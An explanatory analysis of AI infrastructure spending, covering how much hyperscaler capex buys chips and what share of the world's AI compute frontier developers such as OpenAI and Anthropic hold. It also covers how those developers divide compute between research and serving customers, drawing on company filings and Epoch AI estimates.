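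The yearly cost of a data center depends much more on how long the equipment lasts than on how long the building lasts. Epoch AI estimates a yearly cost of about $8.5 billion per gigawatt, including electricity, maintenance and staff. This would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Foxconn expects yearly depreciation of the hardware to be six times the electricity bill of $1.3 billion, or $7.8 billion. If that depreciation covers only the $32.4 billion of racks, they would last just over four years.

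Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost in all of these estimates. Bernstein also puts electricity at $1.3 billion a year, but its price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour is high, and the figure implies that the site runs at full power all year. Epoch AI assumes 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71 percent use, which gives about $0.6 billion.

The lifetimes companies choose for their accounts can be optimistic. Microsoft has raised the expected life of its data centers from 15 years to 25, while ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* cites an average of 11.3 years from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers.

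### What the hyperscalers disclose

Alphabet spends about 60 percent of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and 40 percent on data centers and networking. It reported this split for the third quarter of 2025 (Converge Digest) and again for the fourth (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026 it described its plan to spend $195 to $205 billion that year in the same way (S&P Global, 2026). The proportions stayed about the same while total spending grew. Alphabet's capex reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026).

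Microsoft instead separates short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, from long-lived ones such as buildings. CIO Dive reports that roughly half of Microsoft's spending went to short-lived assets in the third quarter of 2025. This rose to 66 percent over the next three quarters and 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. The 75 percent isn't directly comparable with Alphabet's 60 percent, because Alphabet groups networking with buildings and Microsoft seems to treat it as short-lived. If Alphabet spends 13 percent on networking, as in Bernstein's estimate, its computing and networking equipment together come to about 73 percent.

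A change in accounting could explain most or all of Microsoft's latest increase, which ServerNews interprets as a shift toward equipment that pays for itself quickly. A 15-year lease on a building expected to last 15 years is a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex. Once the company expects the building to last 25 years, the same lease is more like ordinary rent and can drop out of capex. CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* reports that the change lowered Microsoft's 2026 capex forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion, although the company's plans stayed the same.

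The new rule took effect in July, so the missing $15 billion falls in the second half of the year. If half of it falls in the third quarter, capex under the old rule would have been $52.7 billion instead of $45.2 billion. The $33.9 billion of short-lived assets would then be 64 percent of the total, a slightly smaller share than in the previous three quarters.

Microsoft's physical assets grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the company's accounts. Computing equipment made up 57 percent of this growth and buildings 39 percent. Equipment's share of purchases was higher than 57 percent, because the growth figures subtract retired assets, and servers are retired much sooner than buildings. For example, suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers and $40 billion of buildings, and scraps $15 billion of old servers. Servers are 60 percent of its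 purchases but only 53 percent of the growth in its assets.

### How much capex is not for AI?

Some hyperscaler capex isn't for AI. Microsoft's short-lived assets, for instance, include replacements for old servers and network equipment, and some of those servers run databases and email. Epoch AI points out that the companies' accounts don't show exactly how much of the growth in capex is due to AI. News reports often treat all of hyperscaler capex as AI spending. Goldman (2026), for example, counts the full capex of the four largest hyperscalers as spending on AI infrastructure.

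AI's share of capex is hardest to estimate for Amazon, because it also builds warehouses. AWS accounted for 65 percent of Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2026, so AI's share was also 65 percent if all AWS spending was for AI and no other spending was. If a fifth of the AWS spending went to ordinary cloud computing, AI's share was 52 percent. The fifth is only an assumption, and some warehouse robots arguably count as AI, so any figure between half and two thirds is reasonable.

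The $27.6 billion that Amazon spent outside AWS is 13 percent of the four companies' $207 billion for the quarter. That is a low estimate of the non-AI share, because it counts all the other spending as AI. For a high estimate, we can add what the companies spent before the boom. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that hyperscaler capex had quadrupled since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, which puts the earlier level at around $30 billion a quarter. If the companies still spend that much on ordinary servers and offices, the non-AI share rises to $57.6 billion, or 28 percent. That is probably too high, since the earlier spending included some warehouses and some AI, though ordinary cloud computing has also grown since. Around a fifth seems a reasonable central guess.

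AI would then account for 80 cents of each dollar of headline capex. Using Bernstein's figure of 39 percent, about 31 of those cents would buy GPUs or similar chips. Alphabet and Microsoft seem to spend closer to 75 percent on computing equipment, perhaps because they also put new servers into older or rented buildings. If two thirds of that goes to chips, they would account for 40 cents of the headline dollar. Roughly 30 to 40 percent of headline capex therefore buys AI chips.

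Capex can also exclude some AI hardware. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its TPUs, and equipment a company makes for sale counts as inventory rather than capex. Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although the company didn't explain why.

### Paying more for the same compute

The money spent on chips includes a large profit for the supplier. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculates that Nvidia's gross profit (its sales minus the direct cost of making the product) equals about 29 percent of all AI data-center spending, or roughly $10 billion of the $35 billion spent per gigawatt. A higher margin doesn't make today's GPUs faster, though Nvidia uses part of the profit to design better chips.

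If Nvidia's margin is 70 percent, GPUs that sell for $13.7 billion cost $4.1 billion to make. At a margin of 50 percent, which Rasgon considers typical of custom AI chips, the same GPUs would sell for $8.2 billion. The data center would cost about $29.5 billion instead of $35 billion, and a company with a fixed budget could buy almost 19 percent more racks. Conversely, if suppliers raise their margins during a shortage, AI spending rises without any increase in compute.

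Memory has had this effect in 2026. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, again mentioned higher memory and storage costs for the latest quarter. She had earlier attributed $25 billion to component prices. If that amount was part of the $190 billion Microsoft once planned for 2026, price rises made up about 13 percent of the plan.

Buildings and power equipment have become more expensive too. The Information reports that copper rose 45 percent in 2025 and that buyers wait three to four years for a new gas turbine, which lets manufacturers such as GE Vernova raise their prices. Groww puts the cost of the facility at $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, up 47 percent from $7.7 million in 2020. Some of the increase pays for better facilities, because a GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts, while an ordinary rack uses five to ten.

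### Buildings and power are necessary too

Data centers also need to spend money on things other than chips, because GPUs can't train models without power and cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that engineers pack AI chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly. This concentrates a lot of power and heat in a small space, so the chips need unusual buildings.

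A shortage of buildings or power can limit the supply of compute. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that Hood told analysts Microsoft had in recent years been "short the space or the power" to install GPUs and CPUs, and not really short of the chips themselves. For a company in that position, another dollar spent on a power connection adds more compute than another dollar spent on chips. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its capex forecast for the year by another $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers would deliver some computing capacity late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* suggests that these delays may reflect wider problems in the industry, such as electricity shortages and local opposition to new sites.

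A building can also house later generations of chips, so some of today's spending pays for future compute. A building that lasts 15 years could hold two and a half generations of equipment with six-year lives. But it may need expensive changes to accommodate newer racks that need more power. Bernstein's figures imply about 170 kilowatts of site power for each GB200 rack, and Foxconn's imply about 280 kilowatts for each newer Vera Rubin rack.

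This is a good reply to anyone who counts only chips as useful spending. But it doesn't justify counting Amazon's warehouses as AI spending, and higher prices for the same memory still add no compute. For a working AI data center, it makes sense to divide the whole cost, including the building and electricity, among the companies that use its chips, in proportion to their use.

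## How much of the world's AI compute do frontier developers use?

Splitting the cost of data centers by use requires an estimate of who uses the chips. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute. The table gives its figures for the end of 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The true number is as likely to be above the median as below it, and Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it lies within the interval.

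| Developer | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI probably had the most compute, but DeepMind's interval is so wide that it may have had more. The five medians add up to 6.1 million. The low ends add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, but all five estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, a 90 percent interval for the total would run from about 5.2 to 7.5 million. The real interval is probably somewhat wider, because Epoch AI uses some of the same assumptions for several developers.

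These figures include research, training and serving users, which makes them the right numerator for the developer share.

### Chips sold and chips running

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but buyers hadn't installed all of them. Epoch AI estimates how many were running by assuming a fixed lag between sale and use. If the lag is one quarter, the chips running in December were the 16 million sold by the end of September, and the five developers' 6.1 million were 38 percent of the total. If the lag is two quarters, only the 12 million sold by the end of June were running, and the developers' share was 51 percent. Dividing by the full 20 million gives 31 percent, but that total includes chips not yet installed.

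The 51 percent is too high because a longer lag also lowers some of the developers' own figures. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's and Meta's compute from the chips their parent companies have bought, and its central assumption is a lag of about one quarter. With a lag of two quarters, the estimate for DeepMind would fall to about 1.3 million and the estimate for Meta to about 0.8 million. The five developers would then have 5.6 million out of 12 million, or 47 percent.

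A lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its use seems the better assumption. CoreWeave had cut its installation time to weeks by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI points out that chips costing $30,000 to $40,000 each are expensive to leave in storage. But chip makers often record a sale when they deliver chips to the firm that assembles the servers, which can be some time before the owner receives them. Delays also vary a lot. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months.

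The 20 million total is also an estimate, and it is probably a little low because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and omits smaller ones. A higher total would make the developer share a little lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would make the share 36 percent. A reasonable central estimate of the developer share at the end of 2025 is just under 40 percent, and anything from 30 to 50 percent is plausible.

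### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over several years, measured in electric power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI first estimates how much of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is for computing equipment. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the figure covers only that equipment. Otherwise, the figure also includes cooling and other overheads, and the equipment's power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After also allowing for rounding and errors in OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI estimates the equipment's power at 1,950 megawatts, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

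Epoch AI then estimates which chips this power supplies. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips under contracts that last several years, so the chips it adds each year should resemble what Nvidia sold that year, after a delay for installation. For example, an H100 needs 1,500 watts and an older A100 needs 1,000, including each chip's share of the server. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of the two, 60 megawatts would go to H100s and 40 megawatts to A100s, enough for 40,000 of each.

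The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more computation with the same power. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090, but a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. A megawatt therefore powers about 690 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 1,210 with GB200s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. With the mix Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales, a megawatt powers nearly 900, and the total is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A longer installation delay would lower this total a little, because fewer GB200s would have been running by the end of the year.

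OpenAI's cloud bill is a good check because it doesn't depend on the power figure. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides a similar rate by typical rental prices and gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year, that implies about $1.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a plausible price for the time.

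The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate based on the bill is 506,000 H100-equivalents and the estimate based on power is 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power figure directly, while the other method requires guessing both the price and how spending grew within the year.

### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

The estimate for Anthropic also starts from a power figure, but this one comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, OpenAI used the memo to argue that its lead in compute was large and growing, which gave it a reason to choose a low number for Anthropic. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide interval, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of this power supplies Amazon's Trainium2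 chips, which provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that the rest supplies Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 980. The result is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion for 2025 suggests a smaller number of H100-equivalents. The bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's, while the 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic is 74 percent of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. At the price implied by OpenAI's bill, Anthropic's spending would have paid for only about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. But Anthropic probably pays less for the same compute because it uses more custom chips, and it may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

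Data centers known to serve Anthropic support the higher estimate. By the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s. Amazon has the equivalent of about 200,000 more in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably uses, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. Even if Anthropic's total were 700,000, frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute would fall only from 38 to 35 percent.

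SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain of the five, because its parent company has disclosed most of the chips in its two large data centers. Colossus 1 had 230,000 Nvidia chips of two generations, equivalent to 276,000 H100s. The first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to another 278,000. The rest of the estimate covers rented compute, smaller sites and additional parts of Colossus 2 that may already have been running. Epoch AI's documentation puts the total at 635,000 instead of 615,000, but the difference is too small to affect the developer share.

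### How Google and Meta divide their chips

Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they use their chips for so many purposes. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three quarters of them TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million were running. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but DeepMind doesn't necessarily get the other half.

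Google's cloud compute includes the compute that runs Gemini models for business customers, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. Its internal compute covers DeepMind's research and the Gemini app, but also advertising, maps, translation and Google's other uses of AI. If *c* is the cloud business's share of Google's compute, *a* is DeepMind's share of the cloud compute and *b* is its share of the internal compute, then DeepMind's share of the total is *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*. Epoch AI's central values are 50 percent for *c*, 35 percent for *a* and 57 percent for *b*, which give an estimate of 46 percent, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

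The evidence for *a* and *b* is indirect. Epoch AI thinks Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Anthropic probably served all its customers with under a million H100-equivalents, so Gemini's business customers probably used well under a million of the 1.7 million in the cloud half.

For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at research spending. Alphabet reported costs of $16.8 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly AI R&D, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D. Google's own chips probably cost it less than half as much per hour as OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia chips, so DeepMind could have had as much research compute as OpenAI on a smaller budget. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Google, like Meta, probably uses a lot of compute for recommendations.

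The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a higher share, roughly 40 percent of all Google's compute, goes to DeepMind for training, which presumably includes research. If half goes to the cloud business, only 10 percent is left for the Gemini app, search, advertising and all other internal uses. That seems too little, but the two figures may not be comparable, because Google didn't say whether its "half" refers to power, money or processing speed.

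Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that 52 percent of these went to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the rest to the core business, mainly recommender systems. The interval runs from 33 to 81 percent, and Epoch AI describes the estimate as rough and "vibe-sy".

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, but most of its AI spending could still have gone to frontier work. Suppose 70 percent of the capex was for AI and 51 percent was for the core business. The 30 percent that wasn't for AI would all belong to the core business, so recommender systems would account for 21 percent of the total. That is 30 percent of the AI spending, which would leave 70 percent for Meta's frontier work.

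Other evidence suggests a more even split of Meta's compute. Industry analysts estimated on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs were for recommendations. SemiAnalysis assigns about half of the compute Meta added that year to Superintelligence Labs. Little of the compute Meta had agreed to rent was running by December. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 imply that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year, about a third of their contract's full yearly value. Epoch AI adds only about 90,000 H100-equivalents for all of Meta's rented compute.

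How Google and Meta divide their chips is one of the largest uncertainties in the developer share. If DeepMind and Superintelligence Labs each got about a third of their parent's running chips, the developer share would be 33 percent. If DeepMind got two thirds and Superintelligence Labs four fifths, it would be 46 percent. Epoch AI excludes the chips that Google rents to Anthropic from DeepMind's total, so they are not counted twice.

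### Models on other companies' clouds

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts probably leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Azure cloud customers. Those machines may have increased OpenAI's compute by up to about a quarter, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Including them would raise the developer share from 38 to 41 percent.

The developer share is meant to show how much compute these companies could turn to research, so it makes more sense to leave out the Azure chips that serve Microsoft's customers. OpenAI can't take these chips away from those customers to train a new model. The argument for including them is that they run frontier models and OpenAI earned money from them, but it received only 20 percent of the revenue, and it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026.

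Comparisons between developers are slightly unfair because Epoch AI counts the compute used to run Gemini models on Google's cloud as DeepMind's, since both belong to the same company. By its central estimate, this accounts for about 600,000 of DeepMind's 1.58 million. OpenAI's total excludes its Azure compute, which would bring it to about 2.2 million.

Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to its Claude models, and it records all of the revenue, so Epoch AI includes this compute in Anthropic's total. The amount was probably small in 2025. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares that year, which Epoch AI assumes was 20 to 40 percent of what customers spent on Claude through them. That implies those customers spent roughly $1 billion, just under a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research,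 so serving these customers took only about a tenth of its compute. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so either this business has grown very quickly or the estimate for 2025 is too low.

### Owners and users

The five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic had access to nearly half of the five frontier developers' compute but owned almost none of it.

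OpenAI uses a data center in Abilene, Texas, but Oracle reportedly buys all of the chips, and the site's developer, Crusoe, and the investment firm Blue Owl own at least part of the site. By September 2025 it held about 250,000 H100-equivalents, around half of what Oracle had bought from Nvidia that year. Those chips count toward both the hyperscalers' 71 percent and OpenAI's 1.74 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says it is "quite unclear" whether cloud customers, internal laboratories or the hyperscalers' own products use the most of this compute. The 71 percent therefore doesn't measure how much compute the frontier developers have, although it does indicate which companies collect the rent and would bear the loss if demand fell.

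### Who uses the rest?

If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and frontier developers had 6.1 million of them, others had almost 10 million. Only part of that remainder can be attributed to particular users, as the table shows. The figures for Google and Meta follow from Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Other users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Companies in China | About 1.2 million |
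| Meta's recommender systems and other core business | About 0.8 million |
| Google's internal uses outside DeepMind | About 0.7 million |
| Microsoft, to run OpenAI's models | Up to about 0.4 million |
| Tesla, mainly for self-driving | 0.12 million |

These total about 3.3 million, a third of the remainder. The figure for China comes from a press report quoted by chipbriefing in *Weekly*. It counts chips the companies had, some of which may not have been running. Google's cloud customers used about 1.1 million more, but that includes Anthropic's use.

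Nobody has published a full breakdown of the other two thirds. Epoch AI's list of likely users includes smaller developers of language models and companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also includes developers of AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Many of these users rent compute from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or from neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some of which OpenAI uses.

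National governments have also encouraged companies to build AI data centers outside the United States. Nvidia calls this "sovereign AI" and says it brought in 15 percent of the company's data-center revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

The developers' share also depends on whether Chinese laboratories count as frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the five developers are the ones with the most compute. It adds that the leading Chinese laboratories would also qualify because their models are competitive, but Epoch AI hasn't estimated their compute yet. Even if every chip in the table's Chinese total belonged to a frontier developer, the share would rise by only about 7 percentage points, to 46 percent.

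That total is uncertain, however. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records and production data, reports that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. Most of the Chinese compute probably doesn't belong to frontier developers either, since China's technology companies also run recommender systems and serve cloud customers.

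### Changes in 2026

These totals are out of date by late 2026. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 was due to reach $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. Some forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. In the memo reported by Mint, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would reach 7 to 8 gigawatts in 2027 and that its own capacity would be in the low double digits.

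The world's stock has also grown quickly. The amount of AI compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more compute than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has probably grown faster than the world's stock, so the developer share is likely higher now than at the end of 2025.

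Companies also rent chips to one another, which can change the share of compute that frontier developers use. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its two Colossus data centers, but its rental to Anthropic left only about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. In October it was due to start renting about 280,000 more to Google for $920 million a month. The developers' share will fall if Google rents those chips to its cloud customers, but not if it uses them for DeepMind.

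The share also depends on how one measures compute. H100-equivalents compare chips by peak calculation speed, which suits training better than inference, where memory and the connections between chips matter more. Epoch AI has developed a second measure, based on how many requests a chip can handle at once when running AI agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI compute grew 4.6-fold by this measure between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but only 2.6-fold by peak speed.

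Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, made up half of the stock by peak speed but 73 percent by the newer measure. Developers with many Blackwell chips therefore have a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its H100-equivalents. OpenAI is probably one of them, since Blackwell chips already provided most of its compute at the end of 2025. The newer measure is also theoretical. When Epoch AI checked it on the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips handled only about half as much work as predicted.

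## How do frontier developers split their compute between research and serving customers?

The five frontier developers had just under 40 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which they divided between developing new models and serving users. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have accounts that show roughly how they divide it. Both appear to spend more on research than on serving users, but analysts have to infer the split from cost lines that often mix compute with other expenses.

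### Anthropic's prospectus

The best evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 and amended on November 2 to add third-quarter figures. Anthropic reports a single figure for all its compute and infrastructure costs, $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. It also reports a cost of revenue of $2.38 billion, mainly for running its Claude models for paying customers. The compute figure covers nearly all the compute Anthropic uses, because the company rents most of its chips. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, puts the company's capital expenditure for the half-year at only $482 million.

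Tom's Hardware estimates research compute by subtracting the compute used to serve users from the total. The table shows the calculation, with small differences due to rounding.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Minus the cost of serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Minus free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
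| Leaves training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Remainder as a part of all compute | 51% | 66% |

The remainder is a minimum because the calculation treats the whole cost of revenue as compute. If $200 million of the 2026 cost of revenue paid for things like customer support, serving took only $2.18 billion of compute and the remainder was $6.13 billion.

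Tom's Hardware doesn't explain its upper limit for free access, but the figure seems to be based on sales and marketing costs, where Anthropic probably records the cost of free use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that sales, marketing and partnerships cost $120 million in the first half of 2025, almost exactly the limit for that period. A year later they cost $3.2 billion, but $2.7 billion of the increase came from fees to cloud providers and other partners. That leaves about $500 million for free use, advertising and sales staff together, so $640 million is a generous allowance for free use. If Anthropic recorded free use under research, the allowance wouldn't help, because the remainder would still include free use.

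By this estimate, Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion from the first half of one year to the first half of the next. Research and internal use accounted for $4.7 billion of the increase, or 71 percent, so their share of the bill grew. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold.

More efficient models explain part of that difference, but Anthropic was also short of chips. According to the prospectus, customer demand has consistently exceeded the available compute. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that Claude's API was working only 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to April 8, and that some business customers moved to other providers because of the outages. Anthropic could presumably have served more customers by doing less research, so its split reflects how much business it was willing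 to turn away as well as how much compute its customers needed.

Earlier press reports suggested a similar division. Epoch AI used them to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research was 60 percent of the $6.8 billion total. The actual total was $7.33 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). If 60 percent of that was for research, Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion on research, including $1.2 billion in the first half of the year. Research would then have been 64 percent of compute spending in the second half, which is close to the 66 percent for early 2026.

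The share may have fallen since. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's compute spending at $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026 but gives no split. If the cost of serving customers grew in line with revenue, it was about $2.5 billion, a quarter of the total. But Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of the total on short-term compute, which it buys when demand exceeds its capacity. If all of that compute was used to serve paying customers, serving them took at least half of the total. Anthropic expects to use even more short-term compute soon, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

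### What else is in the research figure?

The $5.93 billion includes employees' use of Claude, only some of which is research. More than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026 came from Claude, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The compute Claude uses to write code for a training run helps develop the next model, unlike the compute it uses to draft a contract for the legal department.

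Anthropic's employees probably use little compute for work unrelated to research. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Even if each had used $50,000 of compute for such work in the half-year, the total would have been $265 million, less than 5 percent of the remainder. But use within research may be growing quickly. Rijo quotes a new passage in the amended prospectus in which Anthropic says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

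A bigger problem with using a company's research and development (R&D) expense to measure research compute is that it includes salaries. Anthropic reports a margin of 85 percent for the half-year. OnlyCFO calculates that the margin would be 55.5 percent if half of R&D counted as a cost of serving customers, which implies an R&D expense of about $9.7 billion. If that includes all $5.93 billion of compute, the other $3.8 billion must be pay and other costs. Pay includes shares given to employees, a non-cash expense of $2.2 billion across the whole company. Treating all R&D expense as compute could therefore overstate research compute by more than 60 percent.

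OnlyCFO makes this calculation because models go out of date quickly. Models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company has to keep developing new ones just to retain its customers. This is a good reason to doubt that the 85 percent margin is comparable with an ordinary software company's, but it doesn't change how much compute went into developing models.

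Anthropic also has a lot of discretion in how it assigns the cost of its machines. It runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the bill, as Tom's Hardware points out. Suppose a developer rents 100 chips. Customers need 60 of them at the afternoon peak but only 35 on average over the day, and researchers use whatever is free. If the developer divides the cost by average use, serving customers accounts for 35 percent of it. If it divides the cost by the capacity it must keep ready for the peak, serving accounts for 60 percent. Either method is defensible. Demand for Claude does vary over the day. The Decoder reports that Anthropic temporarily offered double usage outside peak hours.

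The way a company assigns compute costs creates a similar problem. If it counts its expensive short-term compute as a cost of serving customers and its cheaper long-term compute as a cost of research, research will have a larger share of the chips than of the spending. If it applies the average price to both uses, the two shares will be the same.

A company about to sell shares has a reason to count less of its compute cost as the cost of serving customers, because this raises the margin that investors look at without changing the overall profit or loss. But the choice of accounting method probably can't explain the main result. For serving users to take half of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, it would have to cost about $4.5 billion, compared with the $3.0 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for paying and free users. Anthropic would have had to put almost a third of that $4.5 billion in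 the wrong category.

What a company says about one data center also doesn't reveal its overall split. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it said it would mainly use the capacity to raise limits for paying users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. But serving customers from Colossus 1 frees chips elsewhere, which Anthropic can then use for research. Chips aren't fully interchangeable, though. The article suggests that Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it inefficient for training large models, which may be why its owner was willing to rent it out.

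### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's accounts also suggest that research takes more compute than serving users, although by a smaller margin in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI bases its 2024 estimate on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. According to these reports, the year's compute costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over "multiple years", so it must have used more than $1 billion worth. Epoch AI assumes the cost was spread over two years, which implies $2 billion worth. Adding training brings research compute to $5 billion, or 74 percent of the $6.8 billion total.

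The two-year assumption makes little difference to research's share. Research compute was $6 billion, or 77 percent of the total, if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, and 69 percent if it didn't spread the cost at all. The figures could also be wrong because the documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 have since leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, who says the Financial Times independently verified them. The table shows the costs he reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

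| Cost line | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $12.48 billion | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion |

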